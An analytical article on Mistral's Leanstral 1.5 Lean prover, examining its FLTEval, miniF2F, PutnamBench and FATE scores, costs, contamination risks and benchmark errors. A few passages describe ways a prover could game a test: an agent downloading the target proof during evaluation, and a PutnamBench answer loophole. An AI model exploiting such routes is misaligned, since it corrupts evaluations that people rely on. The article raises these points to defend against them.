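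More attempts with the March model would probably not have closed this gap. Going from one attempt to two added 4.4 points, and the next three doublings added 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9. If the gains had kept shrinking by about half each time, the score would have levelled off near 33. Mistral's own table shows diminishing returns from the start, although the company wrote in March that the model "continues to scale linearly". The cost per added point rose from about $4 for the second attempt to about $160 for the last eight.

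Different test conditions may explain part of the improvement. Mistral does not give a token budget for either model on FLTEval, and the July announcement does not name the harness. It was probably Vibe, perhaps in a newer version. The cost estimate for Leanstral 1.5 suggests that the attempts may also have become longer.

### Extra attempts help the new model more

Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the March model's score by 9.1 points and Leanstral 1.5's by 14.3 points, although the new model had fewer failures left to correct. The seven extra attempts solved about 20% of the tasks that Leanstral 1.5 failed on an average single attempt, compared with about 12% for the March model.

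These increases are far smaller than they would be if all the tasks were equally hard. A model with a 28.9% chance of solving any task on each attempt would solve about 93% of them within eight attempts. Leanstral 1.5 solved 43.2%, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty for it.

Dividing a model's single-attempt score by its pass@8 score gives a rough success rate on the tasks it can solve at all. If Mistral calculated both scores from the same attempts, Leanstral 1.5 succeeded on about 67% of its attempts at tasks it solved at least once, compared with 71% for the March model. The new model solved more tasks but was slightly less consistent on them, probably because the additional tasks included many that it solves only occasionally.

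This makes a second or third attempt worthwhile for users. Mistral did not publish the July scores for two, four or sixteen attempts, so it is unclear after how many attempts the gains start to shrink.

How easily a user can benefit from several attempts also depends on the task. Lean can identify a valid proof automatically. But if the model has to invent a definition, eight attempts may produce several different ones that all compile, and without a reference solution, someone has to read them to find the right one. A pass@8 score doesn't account for that work. In March, Mistral called Lean a "perfect verifier", which is fair for proofs but too strong for definitions.

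### Does Leanstral 1.5 beat Opus 4.6?

According to Mistral AI, Leanstral 1.5 surpasses Opus 4.6 on FLTEval at one-seventh the cost. The claim is based on eight attempts by Leanstral and one by Opus. With one attempt each, Leanstral 1.5 trails by 10.7 points, 28.9 to 39.6.

Mistral has not published an Opus score for eight attempts. Apart from random variation between runs, that score cannot be lower than the single-attempt score, and a rise of 3.6 points would match Leanstral's 43.2. The March model gained more than that from its second attempt alone, so Opus could easily have matched Leanstral with two attempts per task, at a cost of about $3,300. If the benchmark has 139 tasks, Leanstral leads by five, and rerunning Opus once could plausibly change its score by several tasks.

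The cost advantage is much more certain. Opus cost $1,650 for one pass through the benchmark. Eight Leanstral attempts cost about one-seventh of that, which is roughly $236, or $29 per pass. The one-seventh figure is rounded, so the actual cost per pass could be between about $28 and $32. If Opus needed two attempts to reach the same score, Leanstral would cost about one-fourteenth as much.

The $29 estimate also suggests that a pass costs about 60% more than in March, when it cost $18. The new model may produce more text per attempt, or Mistral may have assumed a higher price per token. The cost rose faster than the single-attempt score, so each solved problem costs slightly more than before at the same number of attempts. But a user who wants a score of about 29 now pays $29 for one attempt instead of $72 for four.

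Mistral offered both models free or nearly free, so users of its service did not pay these dollar amounts. Mistral does not give the price per token it used to calculate them. Anyone who runs the open weights pays for hardware instead, and the cost depends heavily on how fully they use that hardware.

With one attempt, the March model scored below both of the smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Mistral claimed at the time that it beat Sonnet by 2.6 points, but Leanstral had two attempts in that comparison. In July, Leanstral 1.5 beat Sonnet by 5.2 points and Haiku by 5.9, with one attempt each. The gap behind Opus also shrank, from 17.7 points to 10.7.

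Opus 4.6 is no longer a good guide to what the strongest models can do on this kind of work. In August 2026, a team of agents running a newer Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Larger open models

In March Mistral AI also tested three open models with far more parameters than Leanstral's 119 billion. All three are general-purpose models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLTEval score |
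|---|---|---|---|
| GLM5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | about 16.6 at most |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 20.1 at most |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 25.4 with four attempts |

The figures for GLM5 and Kimi-K2.5 are where Mistral reported that their scores stopped rising. The March model scored higher than both with a single attempt. It needed two attempts to beat the score Qwen3.5 reached with four, and with four attempts it led Qwen3.5 by 3.9 points.

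Mistral described four attempts by each model as the same "cost level", but its text gives no dollar costs for the open models. Qwen3.5 uses about 2.6 times as many active parameters per token as Leanstral, so an attempt of the same length would normally need more computation. Comparing equal numbers of attempts therefore probably understates Leanstral's cost advantage, unless its attempts are much longer.

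These results are good evidence that training for Lean can outweigh a large difference in size. They are weaker evidence about Leanstral's position among open models later in the year, because newer models would need their own tests. In July Mistral reported a wider lead over open models three to ten times larger, but did not give those models' scores in the text. Leanstral 1.5 scores 3.5 points higher with a single attempt than Qwen3.5 did with four attempts in March, when the earlier Leanstral model's single attempt trailed Qwen3.5 by the same amount.

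### Anthropic's proof and later FLTEval scores

A benchmark becomes contaminated when a model's training data include the benchmark's answers. This has been a risk for FLTEval from the beginning, because the project keeps its finished proofs in a public repository. If a model is trained on a recent copy, its training data may include the solution to a pull request that it later has to complete.

This complicates the comparison between the two Leanstral models. Mistral trained the second one later, so its data may include solutions that were not public when Mistral trained the first. The effect could be small or zero if Mistral excluded the project from its data or chose only recent pull requests, but Mistral does not mention either precaution in its announcements. The only hint about timing is from a different example in March, when Mistral said it had not trained on Lean 4.29.0-rc6 because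 that version was too new. The pull requests' dates and each model's training cutoff would show how many tasks could be affected.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a much larger public source of related material. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A comparator confirmed that the proof's main statement matches the one in Mathlib, and *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

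The agents worked from 7 to 17 August, after Mistral had released both Leanstral models, so their proof cannot have affected the March or July scores. It could affect scores for models trained on code published from September onwards, including any successor to Leanstral 1.5.

Those models would not simply find the FLTEval answers in Anthropic's files, because the two projects follow different proofs. In *FLT*, a post on the blog Xena, Buzzard explained that Anthropic formalised a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor of the original argument by Wiles and Taylor. That argument depends on earlier results, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's level-lowering theorem. The Imperial project follows a more modern proof based on ideas of Khare, Taylor and others. The theorems near the end of one proof may therefore have no counterpart in the other.

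Overlap is more likely among the more basic results. Both routes use elliptic curves and Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to polynomial equations, and both need a lot of supporting algebra. A basic fact about one of these objects, proved in a pull request, may have a close equivalent among Anthropic's 29,500 theorems. If the two projects define the object differently, the equivalent proof could be hard to copy directly, but a model might still learn the main idea, or which Mathlib lemmas to use, and adapt the proof.

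Opinions differ on how easily others can build on Anthropic's code. Buzzard wrote that such AI-generated work is "now robust enough to be built upon". *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that Anthropic's repository is an unmaintained research artifact that accepts no contributions, and that a successful check of the final theorem does not make the definitions and module structure suitable for reuse. If the code is hard to reuse, a model could copy less of it directly on FLTEval, but it could still learn proof techniques from the code during training.

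A model can also find answers during the test. A code agent that can run shell commands and access the internet could download Anthropic's proof, or the merged pull request it is supposed to reproduce. Mistral does not say whether it blocked internet access during FLTEval, so anyone repeating the test should block it and check the logs.

An evaluator could avoid most of the older contamination by taking tasks from pull requests opened after a model's training cutoff, and could report these tasks separately from the original set. The Imperial repository was still changing after Anthropic's release, and Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a build from 19 September 2026. However, contributors may start adapting parts of Anthropic's proof, so even a new pull request could contain a theorem that has been public since September. Searching Anthropic's repository for close matches before adding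 a task would catch some of these cases.

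## Competition problems: miniF2F, PutnamBench and the effect of a larger token budget

Mistral also tested Leanstral 1.5 on two older collections of standalone competition problems. The model solved every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench.

Mistral published no score for the March model on miniF2F or PutnamBench, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The download page for Leanstral 1.5's weights lists no benchmark scores, and the promised technical report does not seem to have appeared. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), an October paper about a prover built on Leanstral 1.5, still cites the March announcement for the model.

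### miniF2F before Leanstral 1.5

miniF2F has 488 Lean statements, 244 for validation and 244 for testing. The problems come from high-school competitions, including the American AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and range from elementary exercises to Olympiad level.

Developers are supposed to tune a prover on the validation problems and keep the test problems for the final measurement. Tsoukalas (2024) pointed out in *PutnamBench*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that many have used the validation problems for more than evaluation. Leanstral's 100% on the test problems is therefore better evidence of its ability than its 100% on the validation problems.

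A month before Mistral's announcement, the best open provers that write a whole proof at once were still a few points short of 100%. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports solving 227 of the 244 test problems (93.03%) with 2,048 attempts at each. The table shows its results alongside those of earlier open models.

| Prover | Parameters | Score with 32 attempts | Best score (attempts) |
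|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, revising its proofs | 32 billion | 90.4% | 92.6% (1,024) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |

The larger Pythagoras-Prover beat the best earlier score in the table by one problem. Its main advance was efficiency. Leang and colleagues trained it on about 800,000 examples with Lean-checked proofs, moving from easy problems to harder ones. They then used a language model to alter the statements and had the prover write proofs for the new versions, bringing the total to about 2 million. To save computation, they did not check most of the added proofs, but 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 passed. Reinforcement learning, a major part of Leanstral's training,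 added only a modest gain for Pythagoras-Prover.

Leanstral 1.5 solved all 244 test problems, but the test conditions differed too much for its 7-point lead over Pythagoras-Prover to be a measure of skill. Pythagoras-Prover writes each proof from scratch, in at most 30,000 tokens and without feedback from Lean's error messages. Mistral doesn't report the number of attempts or the token budget for its miniF2F result, and it probably let Leanstral revise its proofs. Two systems outside the table, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Apple's Hilbert, had already solved more than 99% of the test problems in 2025.

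### Uses for a saturated test

A test can no longer rank provers once several of them solve every problem. It also can't show whether Leanstral improved, because the March model might have scored close to 100% too. The result is also limited evidence of reliability, since a prover that fails on 1% of similar problems would still solve all 244 about 9% of the time.

miniF2F is still useful for finding faults. If a new version of Leanstral dropped to 97%, its developers would know that something had broken, and they could look at the seven or so failures individually. The number of tokens or attempts that a prover needs to reach 100% would also be informative, but Mistral has not published these figures.

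Provers can also be tested on altered versions of the miniF2F problems. Leang and colleagues made a set called MiniF2F-ALF by having a language model rewrite each of the 244 test statements five times and keeping the two versions that differed most. Every prover they tested did worse on the new set. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 88.1% to 83.6% and the larger Pythagoras-Prover from 89.8% to 85.0%, although Pythagoras-Prover had trained on similar alterations. The provers may have partly memorised the originals, or some of the new statements may be harder or even false, since the researchers checked that each was well formed but not that it was provable.

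A perfect score on school competition problems guarantees little about harder material. Jana and colleagues gave Leanstral 1.5 and its tools 771 advanced theorems with proofs in ordinary English, most of them translated from the library of another proof assistant, Mizar. In four attempts, it translated the statement correctly and produced a checked proof of it for 12.6% of the theorems. This task is more demanding than miniF2F because the mathematics is more advanced and the model has to write the Lean statement itself. Other provers show a similar drop. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes one that solved nearly all the tasks in several established benchmarks but only 52.7% of a sample of new statements about Rust programs.

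### PutnamBench and one of its statements

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has two three-hour sessions of six problems each, labelled A1 to A6 and B1 to B6. The maximum score is 120 points, and the median is typically zero. A team at the University of Texas at Austin wrote formal versions of the problems by hand for PutnamBench, whose website lists 672 in Lean 4, along with versions for two other proof assistants.

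One of the easiest, problem B1 from 1988, asks for a proof that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive integers. The Lean statement has five parts, and a prover must leave all of them unchanged:

1. `theorem putnam_1988_b1 :` names the theorem after the year and the problem.
2. `∀ a ≥ 2, ∀ b ≥ 2,` means "for every a and b that are at least 2". A composite number is a product of two such factors, so the statement refers to a and b and never needs the word "composite".
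3. `∃ x y z : ℤ,` means "there exist integers x, y and z".
4. `x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0` requires all three to be positive. The symbol `∧` means "and".
5. `a*b = x*y + x*z + y*z + 1` is the equation that the numbers have to satisfy. Another `∧` joins it to the conditions before it.

The website also prints a proof by the language model GPT-4o. It begins with the tactic `intro`, which takes two arbitrary numbers a and b, and names the assumptions that they are at least 2. The next step contains the only real idea, which is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. The tactic `constructor` then splits off the conditions one at a time, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, proves that each chosen value is positive. For instance, a − 1 is greater than 0 because a is at least 2. Finally, `ring` expands both sides of the equation and confirms that they match:

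(a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab

Most Putnam problems need far longer proofs, and about 60% also ask for an answer, such as a number or a formula. PutnamBench stores the answer separately from the theorem, so an evaluator can either supply it or make the prover find it, which can be the hardest part of a problem.

Withholding the answer also creates a loophole. In the forum discussion, Adam Topaz showed that, for a question of the form "is P true?", a prover could give P itself as the answer and then only have to prove that P is equivalent to P. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only a plain "true" or "false". Tsoukalas, who helped create the benchmark, avoided the issue by inserting the correct answers before testing any models. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) also states that its prover, which solved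 all 672 problems, received the answers. Mistral does not say which version of the task it used.

When PutnamBench appeared in July 2024, the methods its creators tried proved only one of its 640 Lean statements. By March 2025 the best prover had solved 8 of 657, and four general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had solved none with one attempt per problem. Tsoukalas reported that the general-purpose models' proofs often looked right but failed on syntax, and argued that models needed to read Lean's errors and revise, which Leanstral does.

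### Raising the budget from 50,000 to 4 million tokens

Mistral AI tested Leanstral 1.5 on PutnamBench with eight attempts per problem and varied the token budget of each attempt. The announcement gives the number of problems solved at four budgets. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those numbers, show the average effect of each doubling of the budget since the previous row.

| Tokens per attempt | Solved | Share of 672 | Extra problems per doubling | Share of unsolved problems solved per doubling |
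|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 6.5% | – | – |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36.3% | 100 | 17% |
| 1 million | 493 | 73.4% | 107 | 31% |
| 4 million | 587 | 87.4% | 47 | 31% |

Raising the budget from 200,000 tokens to 1 million is a fivefold increase, or about 2.32 doublings. The 249 extra problems therefore average 107 per doubling.

Each doubling of the token budget solved about 100 more problems up to 1 million tokens, and fewer than half as many after that. The last column suggests that the gains shrank because fewer problems were left. Above 200,000 tokens, each doubling solved about 31% of the problems still unsolved, but by 1 million only 179 remained. At that rate, a budget of 8 million would solve about 26 of the remaining 85. The true number could well be lower, since problems still unsolved after eight long attempts are likely to be the hardest.

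Returns fall much faster when measured per token. Between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, the model solved about 133 more problems for each additional 100,000 tokens of budget. That figure fell to about 31 between 200,000 and 1 million tokens, and to about 3 between 1 million and 4 million. These are token budgets, and actual use can be lower because an attempt stops when it finds a proof.

Mistral AI describes the curve as the strongest test-time scaling it has seen from a formal-reasoning model, meaning that the score rises a lot when the model gets more computation per problem. But the curve's steepness is a poor basis for comparing provers. In the discussion that Tsoukalas started, Will Sawin pointed out that a score can't keep rising by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, because it would eventually pass 100%. A prover with a steep curve at one budget may therefore fall behind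 at another. Sawin recommended comparing provers at equal computation.

Token use allows a rough comparison between Leanstral and Pythagoras-Prover. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 problems with 32 attempts per problem, which used about 600,000 tokens at an average of about 18,700 per attempt. Leanstral solved 44 with eight attempts of up to 50,000 tokens, or at most 400,000 per problem. With short attempts, Leanstral was therefore no better than Pythagoras-Prover, which receives no error messages from Lean. With a much larger budget of 2,048 attempts, or about 38 million tokens per problem, Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 problems, while Leanstral solved 587 with at most 32 million tokens per problem.

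The two models differ in size and training, so attempt length can't account for the whole gap. But the result counts against one explanation Leang and colleagues suggested for their own scores, which is that revision can be brittle because later rounds build on an early mistake. With a similar amount of computation, Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 problems using fresh attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 using revision. Goedel-Prover-V2 had three rounds per attempt. Leanstral has room for many more, and can abandon a failed approach and start again within the same attempt.

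Mistral's curve doesn't show whether longer attempts work better than more attempts. Eight attempts of 4 million tokens have the same total budget as 32 attempts of 1 million, but Mistral published only the first result. Mistral also doesn't say whether it ran a separate test at each budget. If it ran the longest attempts once and counted how many had succeeded within each smaller budget, the curve could never go down, and its steady rise would be partly due to the method.

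### Why the curve does not measure progress since March

The curve covers only Leanstral 1.5. It shows how much that model gains from longer attempts, which can help users decide how long to let it run. Measuring the improvement since March would require running the March model on the same problems, with the same token budgets and software.

Without that curve, the published figures fit very different explanations. The March model might have solved 560 problems at 4 million tokens, in which case most of the score would come from the budget. Or it might have stalled at 200 because it lost track of its work in long attempts, and the new training may have fixed this. The FLTEval results don't settle the question, because a 7-point gain there on a single attempt could accompany either a large or a small gain on PutnamBench.

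Since both sets of weights are public, an outside group could run the missing test by giving the March model eight attempts of 200,000 tokens and comparing its score with Leanstral 1.5's 244. This would take at most 1.1 billion tokens, a twentieth of the maximum for the full 4-million-token run. The budget falls on the steepest part of the curve, so a difference between the models should be easy to see, but the test would miss any difference that appears only in very long attempts.

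A fair comparison would run both models in the same harness, because the harness alone can change a score a great deal. Jana and colleagues used an automated search to improve the harness around Leanstral 1.5 without changing the model's weights. The model then produced Lean code that compiled for 84.4% of their 771 problems, up from 57.6%, and a correct statement with a complete proof for 22.6%, up from 15.7%. If Mistral's Vibe harness improved between March and July, the March model might also score higher in the newer version.

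### False statements and changing versions

PutnamBench's creators checked one another's work, but forum members began finding misformalised statements within an hour of the announcement. The formal version of one problem measured the area of a triangle in three-dimensional space as a volume, which is zero for every triangle.

Ordinary division can cause the same kind of error. Putnam 1999 B3 involves a sum over pairs of positive integers m and n for which m/n lies between 1/2 and 2. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0 and 5/2 becomes 2. If the condition uses this division, it also admits 1/5, which is too small, and 5/2, which is too large. The sum then has extra terms, and the original answer may no longer be correct. A later correction made Lean treat the fractions as real numbers.

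Two other faults in the first release came from Lean's conventions. In Putnam 2008 B5, the formal statement gave conditions as default values. Lean uses a default only when someone applies the theorem without filling in that argument, so inside the proof the condition could be anything. Elsewhere, Lean silently treated undeclared names as new variables, so the statement had to hold for every value of them.

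Errors like these are easy to miss until someone tries to prove the statement. Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, found counterexamples to 15 PutnamBench statements, about 2% of the total. It suggested a correction for each and proved the corrected versions, and the benchmark's maintainers verified the results. These repairs contributed to its score of 668 out of 672 in January 2026.

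On a version with those 15 false statements, no prover could have validly proved more than 657 problems. Mistral does not specify which version it used in July. If it used the repaired version, Leanstral solved 87.4% of the 672 problems. All of them were probably provable, since Aleph had proved all 672 by August, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). If Mistral used an old copy, Leanstral solved 89.3% of the 657 provable problems. Counting disproofs as solutions would change the score again, but Mistral does not mention any for PutnamBench.

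Repairs can also lower a score, because a prover may lose a point it gained by proving a statement much easier than the original problem. Statements that are too easy are harder to find than false ones, because nobody has a reason to recheck a problem after a successful proof.

PutnamBench has also grown, from 640 Lean statements in July 2024 to 657 in March 2025, then to 660 and 672. The last 12 added match the number of problems in one year's exam. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) compares the prover's score at the time, 637 of 672, with a previous best of 462 of 660.

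Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 beat Seed-Prover 1.5 on PutnamBench, 587 to 580, but the two scores may be based on different numbers of problems. Leanstral's is out of 672. *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists Seed-Prover's 580 as 87.9%, which is correct only for a total of 660. If that is right, Seed-Prover solved a slightly larger share of its problems than Leanstral did, 87.9% to 87.4%. On the same 660 problems, Leanstral's score would be between 575 and 587, depending on how many of the other 12 it solved, so it could be ahead or behind.

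## Graduate and doctoral algebra: FATE-H and FATE-X

FATE-H and FATE-X test abstract algebra, with problems closer to modern research than competition problems are. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 solved 87 of the 100 problems in FATE-H and 34 of the 100 in FATE-X, and in July the company described both scores as a new state of the art. No FATE score has been published for the March model, so the size of the improvement is unknown here too.

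### Where the problems come from

FATE stands for Formal Algebra Theorem Evaluation. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) places FATE-H at the level of honours exams and graduate courses, and FATE-X at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. An easier set, FATE-M, has 150 textbook exercises.

Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in pure algebra spent four days choosing 400 candidate problems. They drew on more than 20 textbooks, university exams, research papers and the Stacks Project, an online reference on algebraic geometry. Five Mathlib contributors then formalised 100 problems for each test, and two reviewers corrected the results.

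About two-thirds of FATE-H covers groups, rings, fields and other standard topics in abstract algebra. These topics make up about a third of FATE-X, and most of the rest is commutative algebra, the study of rings in which the order of multiplication does not matter.

The type of reasoning also changes from FATE-M to FATE-X. Jiang and colleagues compare three problems about groups that are not simple. All three rely on Sylow's theorem, which limits how many subgroups of certain sizes a group can have. The FATE-M problem requires the theorem for only one prime number. In the FATE-H problem, the solver must apply it to every prime factor of the group's size and count elements until they reach a contradiction. On the FATE-X problem, this method leaves several cases open, so the solver must find a new subgroup and start the analysis again.

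PhD students and postdocs in algebra solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they received and 21% of the FATE-X problems. Leanstral scored higher on both, but the participants had only two and a half hours for five problems and wrote ordinary proofs instead of Lean proofs.

### One statement from FATE-H

One FATE-H problem concerns K, the field of fractions of polynomials in t with coefficients in F₄, the field with four elements. F is the smaller field built from F₄ and t⁴ + t. The task is to prove that K is Galois over F, which here means that K is formed by adding to F all the roots of some polynomial over F with no repeated roots.

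Without its name and a type annotation, the Lean statement has four parts:

1. `GaloisField 2 2` is the field with 2² elements, F₄.
2. `RatFunc (GaloisField 2 2)` is K. Lean writes the variable t as `X`.
3. `(GaloisField 2 2)⟮X ^ 4 + X⟯` is F. The special brackets mean "the smallest field that contains F₄ and this element".
4. `IsGalois`, followed by F and K, is the claim to prove.

On paper, the proof takes a few lines. The polynomial Y⁴ + Y − (t⁴ + t) has coefficients in F, and t is one of its roots. For any c in F₄, t + c is also a root. This is because 1 + 1 = 0 in these fields, which gives

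(t + c)⁴ + (t + c) = (t⁴ + t) + (c⁴ + c)

and every c in F₄ satisfies c⁴ = c, so the last bracket is c + c = 0. The polynomial therefore has four different roots, all of them in K, and adding t to F already produces the whole of K.

A Lean proof has to justify every step this argument skips. It needs the Mathlib lemma for c⁴ = c, a proof that the four roots are distinct, and a proof that F and t together generate K. It also has to convert t⁴ + t between F and K, because Lean treats the element of F and the element of K as two objects of different types.

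### Why algebra is hard for a prover

In the 1988 Putnam problem, the tactics `linarith` and `ring` finished the proof once the prover had chosen the right numbers. Much of abstract algebra has no such shortcut, and a prover makes progress mainly by finding and combining existing theorems. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues found in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) that their prover searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on FATE-H and once or twice on Putnam problems.

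In FATE-X, 38% of the problems use concepts that Mathlib lacked when Jiang and colleagues built the test, such as Gorenstein rings. The files for these problems define the missing concepts before stating the problem, with an average of 2.4 new definitions each. The definitions can build on one another. For example, one file defines an "almost integral" element and then uses it to define a "completely integrally closed" ring. Mathlib has no lemmas about a definition that exists only in one file, so the prover has to work out the basic facts itself.

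Type classes add another difficulty. Lean uses them to find the structure on a type automatically, such as the fact that it is a field. Before Lean can interpret the claim that K is Galois over F, it has to establish that F and K are fields and that elements of F can multiply elements of K. In more advanced problems, these requirements form long chains, and if one requirement is missing, Lean reports an error even when the mathematical idea is correct.

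In the first results on FATE, the best models in 2025 solved three problems in FATE-H and none in FATE-X, with 64 attempts per problem and no feedback from Lean. Jiang and colleagues had experts read the informal reasoning that came before the Lean code. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, had a correct informal proof for 71 of the FATE-H problems on a single attempt, but it produced no valid Lean proof in 64 attempts. Of the 71 attempts with correct informal proofs, 70 used Mathlib incorrectly or cited results that do not exist, and 70 contained mistakes in using Lean itself.

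An agent such as Leanstral can correct many of these errors by reading Lean's messages, which probably explains a large part of the rise from 3 to 87. The mathematics in FATE-X is also harder. DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were correct for only 33 of the FATE-X problems, so even translating them perfectly into Lean would not have produced a high score.

### Leanstral 1.5 and its chosen rivals

Mistral compared Leanstral with Seed-Prover 1.5, AxProverBase and Goedel-Architect. It did not publish the number of attempts or the token budget for FATE. The FATE runs may have used the same settings as the PutnamBench runs, eight attempts of up to 4 million tokens, but this is a guess.

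| Prover | Conditions | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | not published | 87 | 34 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 days on an H20 chip per problem | 80 | 33 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean agent alone | 8 attempts, each with up to 8 rounds | 57 | 10 |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 attempt with up to 50 revisions | 66 | 24 |
| Goedel-Architect | – | – | – |

The two Seed-Prover rows show how much the conditions affect the scores. The agent alone works in rounds of at most 64,000 tokens and starts each new round from a summary of the last, which allows it about 4 million tokens per problem. The full system adds a model that writes informal proofs and another that breaks them into lemmas, and uses far more computation. It solved 23 more problems on each test than the agent alone. Leanstral's scores are close to the full system's, but Leanstral's efficiency can't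 be judged without knowing its token budget.

AxProverBase is a simple program that lets a general model write a proof, read Lean's errors and try again. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports its scores for a single attempt, at an average cost of $12.60 per problem across several benchmarks. If Leanstral had eight attempts, part of its lead comes from the extra seven. But AxProverBase had the advantage of web search, which may find solutions to textbook and exam problems.

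The Goedel-Architect row is empty because Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested *Goedel-Architect* on five benchmarks that did not include FATE. Mistral may have run it on FATE, but the announcement does not describe such a test or give a score in the text.

### How much a small lead means

Leanstral beat Seed-Prover 1.5 by one problem on FATE-X, 34 to 33. To judge how much that means, suppose the 100 problems are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar ones. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary from one sample to another, is then

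√(0.34 × 0.66 / 100) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points. Seed-Prover's score has almost the same standard error. If each prover had faced its own sample of 100 problems, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 6.7 points, so a lead of one or two problems would be very weak evidence that one prover is better.

The 7-point lead on FATE-H is larger, but it is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, which is 5.2 points. Leanstral's 21-point lead over AxProverBase on the same test is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though a difference in the number of attempts could account for some of it.

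Since all the provers faced the same problems, a more precise comparison is possible. Problems that both provers solved, or both failed, don't help to separate them. Only those that one prover solved and the other did not are informative, and if the two were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. Leanstral's 87 and Seed-Prover's 80 on FATE-H fit several different splits:

| Solved only by Leanstral | Solved only by Seed-Prover | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal provers |
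|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 12 | 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 13 | 30% |

Mistral's announcement does not list the problems Leanstral solved, so readers cannot tell how much its seven-problem lead over Seed-Prover on FATE-H means. The lead is fairly strong evidence that Leanstral is better at this kind of problem if it solved everything Seed-Prover did and seven more. If each prover solved many problems that the other could not, the evidence is weak, and running both would be more useful than choosing one. The one-problem lead on FATE-X would not be convincing even with a full list.

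### Later results with better search tools

Two teams later used FATE-H to test search tools for Mathlib. They gave the tools to general-purpose models, and neither team tested Leanstral.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Finder V2*, trained a search engine on short, vague queries because people and coding agents rarely type out a full theorem when they search. They gave it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5 with a spending limit of $1 per problem. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, built a tool that finds Mathlib entries matching a query and then follows links to the results those entries depend on, so it can find useful lemmas that share little wording with the query. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and limited it to 32 turns.

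The table shows the FATE-H scores from both experiments. The Sonnet 5 scores are averages of three runs. The Gemini scores come from the version in which the model also received a record of repeated dead ends, and the search tools were in the mode that plans queries before the first proof attempt.

| Search tool | Sonnet 5, $1 per problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 52 |
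| LeanExplore | 27.3 | – |
| Lean Finder | 30.7 | – |
| LeanSearch v2 | 36.0 | 73 |
| Lean Finder V2 | 39.3 | – |
| Lean Graph Search | – | 81 |

Xu and colleagues label their final scores pass@32, but the 32 refers to revisions within a single attempt. Lean Graph Search added 29 points to Gemini's score and raised the total cost of the test by 22%.

With Sonnet 5, good search added only about 5 points, and two of the older tools lowered the score. Lu and colleagues suggest that, on a fixed budget, a search tool helps only if its results are relevant enough to be worth reading. A full run with Lean Finder V2 cost about $90, or $2.29 per solved problem, compared with about $2.76 per solved problem without a search tool.

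LeanSearch v2 appears in both experiments, and its score was twice as high with Gemini. The model, the budget and the way the agent used the tool all differed, so comparing Lean Graph Search's 81 with Lean Finder V2's 39.3 doesn't show which tool is better. For the same reason, neither score can be fairly compared with Leanstral's 87. Mistral does not state which search tools Leanstral had on FATE, and a better one might raise Leanstral's score too.

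The three runs by Lu and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much a FATE score varies when the same system repeats the test. The standard deviation was about 1 point, because most problems had the same outcome each time. That is far below the standard error of nearly 5 points for a score of 39 out of 100, but it is enough to reverse a one-problem lead.

### Does Mistral's record still stand?

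Leanstral's 87 on FATE-H is higher than any score in these later experiments, although neither search experiment was designed to reach the highest possible score. *Maestro* (2026), an October paper about a system that coordinates general-purpose models, reports records on several other benchmarks, but none of its headline results is on FATE. Leanstral's 87 therefore appears to remain the highest reported score on FATE-H.

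Leanstral 1.5's standing on FATE-X is less certain. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), another October paper, includes FATE-X among the tests for a newer prover called h1. Mistral's 34 was the record claimed in July, but calling it the current record would require comparing it with h1's score.

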